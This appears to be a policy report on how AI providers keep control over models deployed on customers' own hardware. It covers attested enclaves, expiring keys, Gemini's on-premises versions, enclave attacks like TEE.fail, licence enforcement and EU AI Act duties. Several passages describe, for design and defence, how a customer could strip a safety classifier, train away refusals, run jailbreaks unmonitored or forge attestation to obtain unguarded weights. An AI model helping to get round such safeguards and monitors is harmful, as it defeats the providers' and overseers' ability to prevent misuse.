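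Britain has tried inspecting a foreign supplier's technology domestically. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff had British security clearance, and a board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later supervised it. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in the networks. The centre looked for product flaws rather than misuse by users, but a domestic AI monitor would face the same difficulty with a detector supplied from abroad.

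### The case for the deployer's judgement

There are reasons beyond convenience to give the customer the final say. The customer usually has the facts needed to distinguish criminal activity from legitimate work. It answers to local courts, and its staff may already have clearance to read the material. Large firms have monitored employees for insider threats for years. Hugging Face's investigators also showed what can go wrong when a provider's systems assess an emergency from the prompts alone.

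These reasons are good for a bank with its own security team but much weaker for customers without one. In a firm of twenty people, the person who receives the alert may be the one who lost the key or is misusing the model. The victims of an attack are also usually outsiders, so the customer has less reason to act quickly.

Under PSP, the customer decides who reads its text and OpenAI decides whether to keep supplying the model, which is closer to a sensible division of authority. A domestic reviewer could hear appeals that depend on confidential material. A provider has a strong argument for acting on a biological weapons alert before the appeal, because one missed case could be catastrophic. False alarms are common in ordinary hacking alerts, so the provider could reasonably give an established customer a day to reply to one.

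### What remains in the provider's hands

Customers keep their own logs mainly for confidentiality, but doing so also reduces what a foreign court can obtain from the provider. In May 2025 a New York court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that API customers with zero retention were unaffected, because it had no logs of theirs to preserve.

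But the location of the customer's storage matters. Anthropic's examples of where EFS customers can keep their logs are services run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all subject to the CLOUD Act. Encryption helps only if the cloud company doesn't also control the key. OpenAI has a separate feature that lets customers manage their own encryption keys. It works with the key services of those same three companies, and a customer that uses a different service has to synchronise its keys to one of them. A European agency trying to avoid American legal orders could end up with both its logs and its keys at an American company.

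PSP's signal could also conflict with the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would keep metadata and telemetry inside the EU by default. A message that an account has set off a severe cyber alert contains no prompt but may well count as metadata. A public body could explicitly permit the transfer, but if it refused, OpenAI would have to run the whole enforcement process in Europe or give up the signal.

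Keeping the logs does almost nothing to meet the other demands. An order like that of 12 June would cut off an EFS customer as quickly as any other, leaving it with a complete archive of its past prompts but no access to the model. The provider's classifiers still block requests that the customer considers lawful, and the customer still can't inspect or retrain the weights.

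## Closed models on the customer's hardware, protected by attested enclaves

When a provider installs a closed model on a customer's hardware, the customer could copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Attested enclaves offer a way to prevent both. The provider ships the weights encrypted, and the customer's server gets the key only after its processor proves that the server is running the provider's unaltered software. Google already sells Gemini for customers' premises with this kind of protection, but it has published much more about how enclaves protect the weights than about whether they also keep the safeguards in place.

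### How an enclave proves what it is running

Whoever administers a computer can ordinarily read everything in its memory. An enclave is an area of memory that the processor encrypts with a key that never leaves the processor, so the administrator sees only scrambled data. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. A virtual machine protected like this is called a confidential virtual machine. Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so Nvidia has added a similar mode to its recent GPUs.

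Encryption hides the data, but it doesn't tell anyone outside which software is handling it. The processor therefore measures the software as it loads, feeding it piece by piece into a hash function:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is one component, such as the operating system, the program that runs the model or a settings file. The final value, *m*, is the measurement. The calculation works like the chain of fingerprints that could expose deleted logs. Changing a single character in any component changes *m*.

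To convince somebody at a distance, the processor signs a report containing three items:

R = Sign(m ‖ n ‖ pk)

The remote party chooses a fresh random number, *n*, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The enclave generates a public key, *pk*, that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the enclave can read. The signing key traces back to a secret built into the chip, and the chip's manufacturer certifies the key. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes such a report as proof that the enclave "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run".

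### Who needs protection from whom

Attested enclaves suit cloud computing, where a customer puts data on somebody else's machine and wants proof that the owner can't read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, takes this approach for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside researchers can examine that software. Google's Private AI Compute also addresses the fear that the provider will read or keep the prompts. With both services, the provider still owns the machines and can turn a user away, but it gives up much of its ability to investigate what people are doing.

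On a ministry's server, the roles are reversed, because the ministry runs the machine and the provider wants proof before it hands over a key. Only this second use of attestation can replace any of the control that a provider loses when the weights leave its computers.

One enclave can protect both the customer's prompts and the provider's model. In an article on Gemini for customers' data centres, The Paypers reports that Nvidia's technology protects prompts from being viewed or modified and lets the model's owner guard the model against access and tampering.

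### Encrypted weights on a ministry's server

A provider could deliver a closed model to a foreign ministry as follows:

1. The provider prepares a software image, a complete package that includes the program for running the model. It calculates the image's measurement, *m\**, and adds this to a list of approved versions.
2. The provider encrypts the weights with a secret key, *K*, and ships them to the ministry with the image. The ministry can copy the encrypted file but can't run it.
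3. The ministry starts the image in an enclave. The processor measures it, and the enclave generates its own pair of keys.
4. The provider sends a new random number.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, that number and the enclave's public key. The GPUs produce reports of their own.
6. The provider checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, confirms that the chips have current firmware and compares the measurement with *m\**.
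7. If everything matches, the provider encrypts *K* with the enclave's public key and sends it.
8. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests from the ministry's network.

The provider doesn't see any prompts. Steps 4 to 7 involve exchanging a few short messages, which an official could carry across an air gap on a memory stick.

To make a safety classifier compulsory, the provider includes it in the image, along with its blocking thresholds and the code that sends every prompt and answer through it. If the ministry removes the classifier or relaxes a threshold, the measurement changes and the provider withholds *K*. Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe would suit this arrangement, because the ministry could no longer leave it out. The image must also prevent fine-tuning, or at least test the result. Otherwise, the ministry could train away the model's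 refusals while leaving the classifier in place.

The ministry also has reason to be suspicious, since it is letting a sealed program read its diplomatic cables. It controls its network and can block everything except the messages in steps 4 to 7. But if the enclave could encrypt its outgoing messages, they could contain hidden pieces of a cable. The ministry could insist on messages that its staff can read, because a report contains nothing secret. It might also ask for the source code to build the image itself and check that the measurement matches. A provider may refuse if it wants to keep its classifier's weaknesses from attackers.

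### A key that expires

After step 7, the provider has checked the server once but can't take the key back. It could instead lease the key by attaching an expiry date. The measured software would erase *K* on that date unless the provider had sent a signed extension, which the server could get only by repeating steps 4 to 6.

Suppose the lease lasts *L* days and the ministry renews it every *r* days. At any moment, the ministry has between *L* − *r* and *L* days left. With a 90-day lease and monthly renewals, the ministry could keep working for at least 60 days after the provider cut it off, and the cut-off might take 90 days to take effect. Shortening the lease by a month makes revocation a month faster but also shortens the ministry's protection against a foreign order by a month.

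The lease also limits how long an outdated safeguard can stay in use. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the provider can approve an image with a better classifier and refuse to renew the lease on the old image. Anthropic had a fix for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but a ministry with a 90-day lease could have run the old classifier for up to three months after that. The ministry might want that time to test the new image for the kind of hidden sabotage the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

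Leases work less well across an air gap. A courier has to carry each renewal, so a lease has to run for weeks or months instead of half an hour, and the provider can't end it early. The enclave also can't easily verify the date, because the ministry controls the server's clock and an isolated machine can't get the time from outside. The provider could license a number of tokens instead of a number of days, but the enclave would then need a counter that the ministry couldn't roll back by restoring an old copy of the disk. One solution is to keep *K* only in memory, so that the server needs the provider's approval each time it restarts. A power cut would then leave the ministry without a model until its courier returned with that approval.

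Even with a long lease, the ministry gets confidentiality and limited continuity but little else it might want from sovereignty. A foreign government can still forbid the provider to renew the key, and the ministry can't inspect or retrain the weights or choose which requests the classifier blocks.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

The connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud needs regular contact with Google to keep running. Google Cloud documents a single Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which runs the model in confidential virtual machines. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A Google technician must install the server on site. The server maintains a "heartbeat" with Google over the internet to confirm that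 its software is intact. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

Google describes the heartbeat as a security check, but it would presumably also work as an off-switch, because Google would only have to stop responding. An order like the one of 12 June could then disable the model in about half an hour, even though the customer owns the server and its data has never left the building. Accidentally losing the internet connection could also disable the model.

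Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that the virtual machines and Intel's attestation protect "model weights and prompt data in use". Google's technical description doesn't explain how the server obtains the key to the weights, so Google's design may differ from the general one in the eight steps above. The description also doesn't list a safety classifier that has to run before the model will work.

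The customer's prompts stay on its own network, but some information about the system leaves it. When the preview opened on 3 September 2025, the software sent performance metrics to Google's Cloud Monitoring service, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). That release could not recognise individual users. Customers had to set up access through a service account, which represents a program rather than a person, so even a good monitor would have had trouble working out who sent a suspicious series of requests.

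Google provides safety tools and logs that run on site. SiliconANGLE mentions audit logs and built-in tools for detecting harmful content and enforcing policy. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, announced a gateway that logs every request to a model. Both accounts present the logs as being for the customer's own administrators and auditors, and neither mentions Google receiving them.

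At least some of the filters seem to be optional. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* make the customer solely responsible for the model's output if the customer disables or changes the safety filters, or has Google do so, where the service permits it. An enclave could prevent anyone from removing a filter, but these terms cover customers who run Gemini without one.

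The air-gapped version has no heartbeat. Google supplies the hardware and protects the model largely through its own staff and the customer's promises. Its terms allow generative models there only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer may send requests to the model but may not download any part of it. The customer also has to keep the machines in secured rooms, monitor the building, escort visitors and track who has custody of the storage media. These precautions suggest that Google doesn't rely on encryption alone to protect its weights.

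Operators inside the perimeter could give Google more influence than the term "air-gapped" suggests. They could install a safer model or shut down the current one, and Anthropic can do neither with Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. But the operators work in the customer's building, so a ministry in a dispute with Google could lock them out.

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Flash among the services authorised for US military data classified up to Secret. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, wrote that the air-gapped product was also authorised for Top Secret work.

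The available models have changed faster than the documentation. Google's technical description of the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Sambi announced a preview of the latest Flash models on newer Nvidia hardware in April 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped version by the end of October, alongside open models such as Gemma and Mistral. Yet Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only two models for the air-gapped product in June, both of which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks.

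### What the reseller promises

These servers stop working after half an hour without contact with Google. Cirrascale, an American company that resells Gemini on them, advertises models that run "fully within your control", which is hard to justify given that dependence.

Cirrascale also promises a version that can run disconnected from both the internet and Google. In April 2026 its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described it as a Dell server with eight GPUs, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Driggers said that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and records a violation, and the customer has to send it back to a supplier. New models arrive over a brief private connection, or Cirrascale replaces the whole server.

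Driggers made these claims as a seller, before the product's general release, and they are hard to reconcile with Google's rule that a very similar server needs a constant connection. Google may have agreed to different terms for Cirrascale. It is unclear where a disconnected server would get the model after a power cut. The server that Google certifies has six large drives for the virtual machines' data, so an encrypted copy of the weights may be stored there. But if the server can also recover the key without contacting Google, Google cannot withhold the key when the server restarts.

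Google's plans for Europe would give customers more control. In November 2026 it announced that it would bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of its cloud that local partners operate. 葉 (2026) reported in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that the partner can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates. Customers or partners can also hold the main encryption keys for their data outside Google's infrastructure. Google gave no launch date for Gemini on the service and warned partners that some countries, including France, would require a separate approval.

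| | Connected | Air-gapped | Google Cloud Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The customer maintains the server; Google manages the software | Google, on the customer's site | A local partner |
| How long it works without contact with Google | 30 minutes | No contact needed | Up to 12 months |
| How a new safeguard arrives | Google updates the software | Staff install it on site | Google sends an update, which the partner can block |
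| Gemini's status | Public preview opened September 2025 | Generally available | Announced, with no date |

A French ministry worried about an American order would prefer 12 months to 30 minutes. But with the longer period, a customer that Google wanted to cut off might keep using Gemini for a year, with whatever safety filters were in place at the start.

### Other vendors

Most other leading American developers have kept their closed models in clouds that they or their partners run. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. But Microsoft's commercial Azure OpenAI service still had no on-premises version in April 2025, according to TechTarget. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Department of War covers only cloud deployment, and Anthropic supplies Claude Gov through partners' platforms.

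Some smaller developers will install closed models on a customer's servers. Cohere, a Canadian company, has built much of its business on private deployments. In 2025, the French company Mistral offered Medium 3, a model whose weights it had not published, to customers with as few as four GPUs. A vendor that delivers such weights without an enclave has to rely mainly on its contract to prevent the customer from copying or changing them.

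### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows a model down mainly because the processor has to encrypt data on its way to and from the GPU. Much of this delay is the same for each transfer, however large the job. If encryption adds 2 milliseconds to a step that takes 10, the step takes 20% longer. If the server handles many requests together and the step takes 100 milliseconds, the same delay adds only 2%.

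Measurements follow this pattern but vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an H100 processed 4 to 8% fewer tokens per second, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% for a small Mistral model and 21.1% for a larger Qwen model, also on the H100. On the H200, which Google's connected server uses, *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found high overhead for small batches and lower overhead for large ones. Its added attestation layer had no measurable effect on speed.

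Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of only 1 to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with well-configured software. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40% because of settings an operator could avoid. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same physical machine and reported the bad result along with the good one.

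A small ministry would probably see one of the larger slowdowns because it rarely has many requests to process together. But its server would also be idle much of the time, so users might notice only slightly slower answers. For most customers, speed is no longer a good reason to reject enclaves.

### When the owner attacks the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server, they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves. In some cases these included attestation keys, which sign the reports, from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on the main processor's enclave.

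The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security, but the attacker also needs control of the operating system. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD both published advisories saying that attacks requiring physical access were outside the threats their products are designed to resist, SecurityWeek reported. According to SC Media, neither company planned to issue a mitigation. Newer processors may deal with the weakness, so a provider would need to know exactly which chips a customer has and what protects them.

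The server Google certifies for connected Gemini is broadly the kind of machine the researchers attacked. It has the newer memory and uses Intel SGX for attestation, which CyberInsider lists among the protections that TEE.fail can bypass. This doesn't show that anyone could extract Gemini from it. Google may have added defences it hasn't described, and it manages the server's software, which would make the operating system harder to take over.

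Intel and AMD's position is fairly reasonable for a cloud data centre. An attacker there would have to get past the guards or be an employee willing to risk prison, and the cloud company has a reputation to protect. But a ministry that wants to break into its own server already has physical access and can take as long as it likes.

A stolen attestation key defeats the protocol at step 6. The ministry could sign a report that it was running the approved image while running its own software, and the provider would send *K* to that software. The ministry would then have the decrypted weights, with no classifier and no lease. It would need to succeed only once, and the provider's records would show nothing wrong with the server.

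Enclaves have had other weaknesses. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves in 2023 and a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw that let someone load malicious microcode (a processor's low-level instructions) onto AMD chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a provider can refuse to send *K* to a chip that lacks it. But an air-gapped server is likely to get the update late, and TEE.fail worked even on up-to-date servers.

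An enclave still protects a model from many of the people a provider worries about. A criminal who breaks into a customer's network from abroad can't attach equipment to the server, and neither can a remote administrator. A bank has the money and physical access to attack the enclave, but it would risk a ruinous lawsuit to steal a model it can already use. The protection is weakest against an intelligence service with its own laboratory and little fear of being sued, which may also be the customer whose use of the model worries the provider most.

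Separating the server's owner from its user would help. A local company could keep the server in a guarded building and let the ministry use it over a private line, much as Google's partners would with Google Cloud Dedicated. The ministry would have to trust the company to keep the service running, but not necessarily to keep its prompts private, because the enclave could hide them. The provider would have to trust the company not to help the ministry break into the enclave. Many ministries could accept this for routine work, but perhaps not for their most secret cables.

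### What a matching measurement leaves open

Even an unbreakable enclave would prove only which classifier is running, and that classifier may work badly. An enclave would have attested the faulty software around Anthropic's 2025 prototype, because the provider had approved the version that contained the fault.

A classifier on an isolated server also faces attackers whom nobody is monitoring. A provider can ban an account that tries thousands of jailbreaks on a hosted model, but an intruder or a dishonest official could keep trying on the ministry's server. Tests of Cunningham and colleagues' final system turned up one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. A server that handles one request per second could process that many in less than two and a half days. Automated attempts would probably be worse than those of skilled people, but the attacker could run them for months.

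The provider could program the enclave to lock itself after a certain number of blocked requests, but false alarms make that number hard to choose. If the ministry sends 5,000 harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, as in the same tests, it will block about 2.5 a day. A limit of 50 would then lock the enclave after about 20 days, even if nobody had misused the model. A limit that resets every day would avoid this, but a patient attacker could stay just below it.

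A better design would put a monitor inside the enclave to look for patterns over several weeks, as the systems for customer-held logs do. When the ministry renewed its lease, the enclave could report the category and severity of any alerts, and the provider would know that the approved monitor had produced them. The provider would regain, without seeing any prompts, some of the account-level analysis it loses when a model leaves its machines.

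The monitor would still have trouble telling an authorised security test from espionage, because the enclave cannot check whether the target's owner agreed. If the provider asked about a severe cyber alert, the ministry could say that the work was authorised and the details were secret.

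## What licences, contracts and laws can require

A provider that can't see how a customer uses a model can still require the customer to promise not to misuse it. The promise may be part of a licence for open weights, or of a contract for a closed model that runs on the customer's own machines. It is easy to write and applies even on an isolated network, but enforcing it requires someone to notice a breach and have a way to respond.

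### What users of open weights agree to

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model if copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It forbids no use, and Zhipu has no right to end it. In the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes, Zhipu promises "no regional limits".

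OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which is nearly as permissive. Users also receive patent rights, which they lose if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent. OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss adds one requirement, that users comply with all applicable law. For an army, that mostly means the law of its own country. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss therefore gets much the same freedom that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic.

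Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires much more. A person accepts it by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta. If a user breaks any term, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

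The licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids military use, espionage, writing malware and removing safety measures. It also bars some legitimate uses, such as operating critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company, which would not be allowed to use the model to help manage a city's grid.

The policy also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU. These companies can't legally host the models, but they can still buy products built on them by companies based elsewhere. This is roughly the opposite of what Europe's sovereignty policies are meant to achieve.

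Responsible AI licences (RAIL) are meant to bind each new user of a model to the same restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 under one such licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. It bars uses such as giving medical advice or predicting who will commit a crime, and anyone who shares the model must pass on these restrictions. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, and users are expected to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. On paper, these terms give the developer a hosting provider's powers to block misuse and update the model, but a downloaded copy contains no mechanism for using them.

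Google's terms for air-gapped Gemini are the best public example of a contract for a closed model on a customer's premises. They bind one customer that Google knows, and Google's staff operate the system.

| Terms | Barred uses | Later users | What ends the rights | How the developer could learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-5.2) | None | Must keep the notice | Nothing in the licence | Only by finding copies without the notice |
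| Apache 2.0 with usage policy (gpt-oss) | Unlawful ones | Must receive the licence, but not necessarily the policy | A patent suit ends the patent rights | Outside reports |
| Llama 4 | A long list, including military use | Must receive the agreement; using the model counts as acceptance | Termination by Meta after a breach | Outside reports |
| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | A list of harmful or sensitive uses | Must accept the same restrictions | The copyright licence is irrevocable, but covers only permitted uses | Outside reports |
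| Google's air-gapped terms | Downloading any part of the model, among others | None; the customer can't pass the model on | The end of the contract | Its staff on site |

### The Chinese military researchers and Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers intended the tool to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions.

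Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* barred military use, warfare and espionage, and the original Llama licence also excluded military purposes. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was spending so much on AI.

The breach became known because the researchers had described ChatBIT in a paper that June. Without the paper, Meta would probably never have heard of ChatBIT, because it had no technical means of detecting the breach. Meta's policy for Llama 4 gives an e-mail address for reporting violations, which helps only if someone knows about a violation and wants to report it.

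With the paper as evidence, Meta could have declared the licence terminated and demanded that the researchers delete the model, but it couldn't have checked whether they complied. Meta's licences send disputes to Californian courts, whose judgments would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute. Two years later, no lawsuit or formal termination over ChatBIT seems to have become public.

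Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the offer to allied governments. The Llama 4 policy still bans military use, but Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case. A law-abiding defence ministry must therefore still ask an American company for permission, even though the ban didn't stop the Chinese researchers.

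A Chinese institute starting the same project today would have little need for Llama. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* reports that government services are already deploying GLM-5.2, whose licence does not restrict how it is used.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A contract binds only people who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. If somebody gets Llama from a file-sharing site and never sees Meta's agreement, Meta could argue that using the model counts as acceptance, but a court might not agree. If copyright protects the weights, Meta could sue for infringement instead.

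In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because it covers human authorship and an automatic training process produces the weights. They add that US courts may also reject a contract claim that would recreate copyright where Congress provided none. As of 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. They prefer that legislators decide which uses of AI are unlawful, because private terms can obstruct research and competition.

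Their argument is strongest against terms that protect a developer's business. A judge might be more sympathetic to a term that bans making weapons, especially if the company had clearly accepted it. But nobody has tested this in court, and developers have said little about how they would enforce such terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforce their use policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

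Companies with a reputation and a legal department seem to take the terms seriously anyway, though criminals have no reason to. Oracle reproduces the Llama 3.2 licence in the manual for one of its database products, *Licensing Information User Manual MySQL HeatWave 9.4.0 Commercial*. Databricks, which hosts other developers' models, lists each model's terms and makes its customers responsible for complying with them. Meta's FAQ covers details such as whether an employee of a non-EU company may use the multimodal models while living in the EU.

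A dispute over attribution in March 2026 shows how this pressure works. The American company Cursor launched a coding model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Moonshot's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. After a user found Kimi's name in the software's responses, Cursor acknowledged that it should have mentioned the model. Moonshot then said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised partner, so Cursor may not have breached the licence. Cursor responded within days, without a lawsuit, because it was a known company with customers to lose.

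Licences also settle who pays when something goes wrong. Llama 4 comes without a warranty, and its users assume the risks and must cover third parties' claims against Meta arising from their use. A victim who never agreed to the licence could still sue Meta. Meta could then try to recover the money from the user, but it would have to find the user, and the user would have to be able to pay.

The threat of a lawsuit and a ruined reputation deters a bank, but it has almost no effect on a thief running a model on rented chips under a false name. NVIDIA has a model licence that forbids users to disable the safety guardrails, for example, but that won't deter someone who already plans to break into a hospital's network.

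### Government buyers and lawful use

The US government wants contracts that let it decide how it uses a model. In January 2026, before his dispute with Anthropic became public, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. In March the General Services Administration, which handles much of the civilian government's purchasing, circulated a similar draft clause. It would require AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose, and would bar their models from refusing work because of the suppliers' discretionary policies.

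The point about refusals matters because permission in a contract doesn't change how a model behaves. A vendor can waive its usage policy and still deliver a model trained to refuse certain requests. To comply fully, it would have to identify those refusals and remove them through training, while keeping the ones that stop an intruder.

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War allows use for all lawful purposes but also refers to existing laws and departmental rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government later relaxed a rule, the parties could disagree about which version applies. A vendor that relies on the law to limit how its model is used also has to trust the customer's lawyers, because the customer usually decides first what is lawful.

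European governments have focused more on quality and on the freedom to change suppliers. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025, cover matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. They are voluntary and leave intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract. CFG suggests that public buyers also ask for exit options from proprietary systems and prefer products with published safety evaluations over equally capable ones without them.

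Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers leave with at most two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days. Customers can take their data with them, but the provider keeps the model.

### Clauses that keep a model available

A buyer can protect itself better by negotiating a perpetual right to use one version of a model. Users of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss already have this right for free, which is a large part of the appeal of permissive licences. The vendor of a closed model could sell the same right for a copy on the customer's premises. But the right is worth little if the server stops whenever it loses contact with the vendor, or if the key to the weights expires, so the contract has to cover the key as well as the model.

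Advance notice helps with ordinary changes. Anthropic, for instance, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is enough time to test a replacement. A promise of notice would not have helped on 12 June 2026, when the government's order took effect immediately. Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier that stops performing because the law requires it.

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the product and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software buyers have used such agreements for decades. Escrow for model weights would protect a French ministry quite well if a small vendor failed, but much less well against a US order. An escrow agent in California would have to obey that order, and handing the weights to the ministry could itself count as an export. The parties could store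 the copy in France in advance, with any necessary permission, but US export rules can still apply to technology that has already left the US.

Escrow also creates a security risk for the vendor, because it adds another copy of the weights that could be stolen, and after release the customer has the weights with no classifier or monitoring. An attested enclave could reduce this risk if the ministry held the encrypted weights and the escrow agent, instead of the vendor, held the key. The ministry should also rehearse the release process about once a year to check that it can run the model.

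### Duties under the EU AI Act

Legislation can bind a developer whatever the terms of its licence. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, provide information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

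Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that impose extra conditions above a certain number of users, which seems to rule out Llama 4's licence, where the threshold is 700 million. The OSAI Index (2025), a European guide to the openness of AI models, also records that Llama 4's licence is not a recognised open-source licence.

The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could do harm on a large scale. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if anyone can download it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

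C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* the number of tokens in its training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. By this estimate, such a model would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion at a time and would need nearly 42 trillion. A developer could therefore publish a very capable model and remain below the line, though the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

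The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Özcan and colleagues explain that for open-weight models, whose use developers can hardly monitor, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. Mistral committed to the Code, while Meta publicly refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

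Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties too. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uploads a version without safeguards would normally not take on these duties, even if that version is dangerous.

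The Act places separate duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. If a system is "high-risk", for example because it helps officials assess asylum claims, the deployer must assign people to oversee it, and must watch for problems and report serious incidents. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The provider can't read these logs at will, but an authority can ask for them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

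These rules would greatly improve oversight of a self-hosted system in a hospital or an immigration office, because a regulator could inspect the logs without involving a foreign provider. They would have little effect on the deployments that worry providers most. Criminals who download a model won't register as deployers, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are also the most likely to run on isolated networks.

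### Linking openness to evidence of safety

The Centre for Future Generations would apply the main requirement before release, while the developer still controls the model. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could still be downloaded freely. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't access the weights.

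AI safety institutes would set the thresholds together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that supports specific claims about a model with evidence. CFG would eventually like formal international standards but considers the process of setting them too slow for the current pace of AI.

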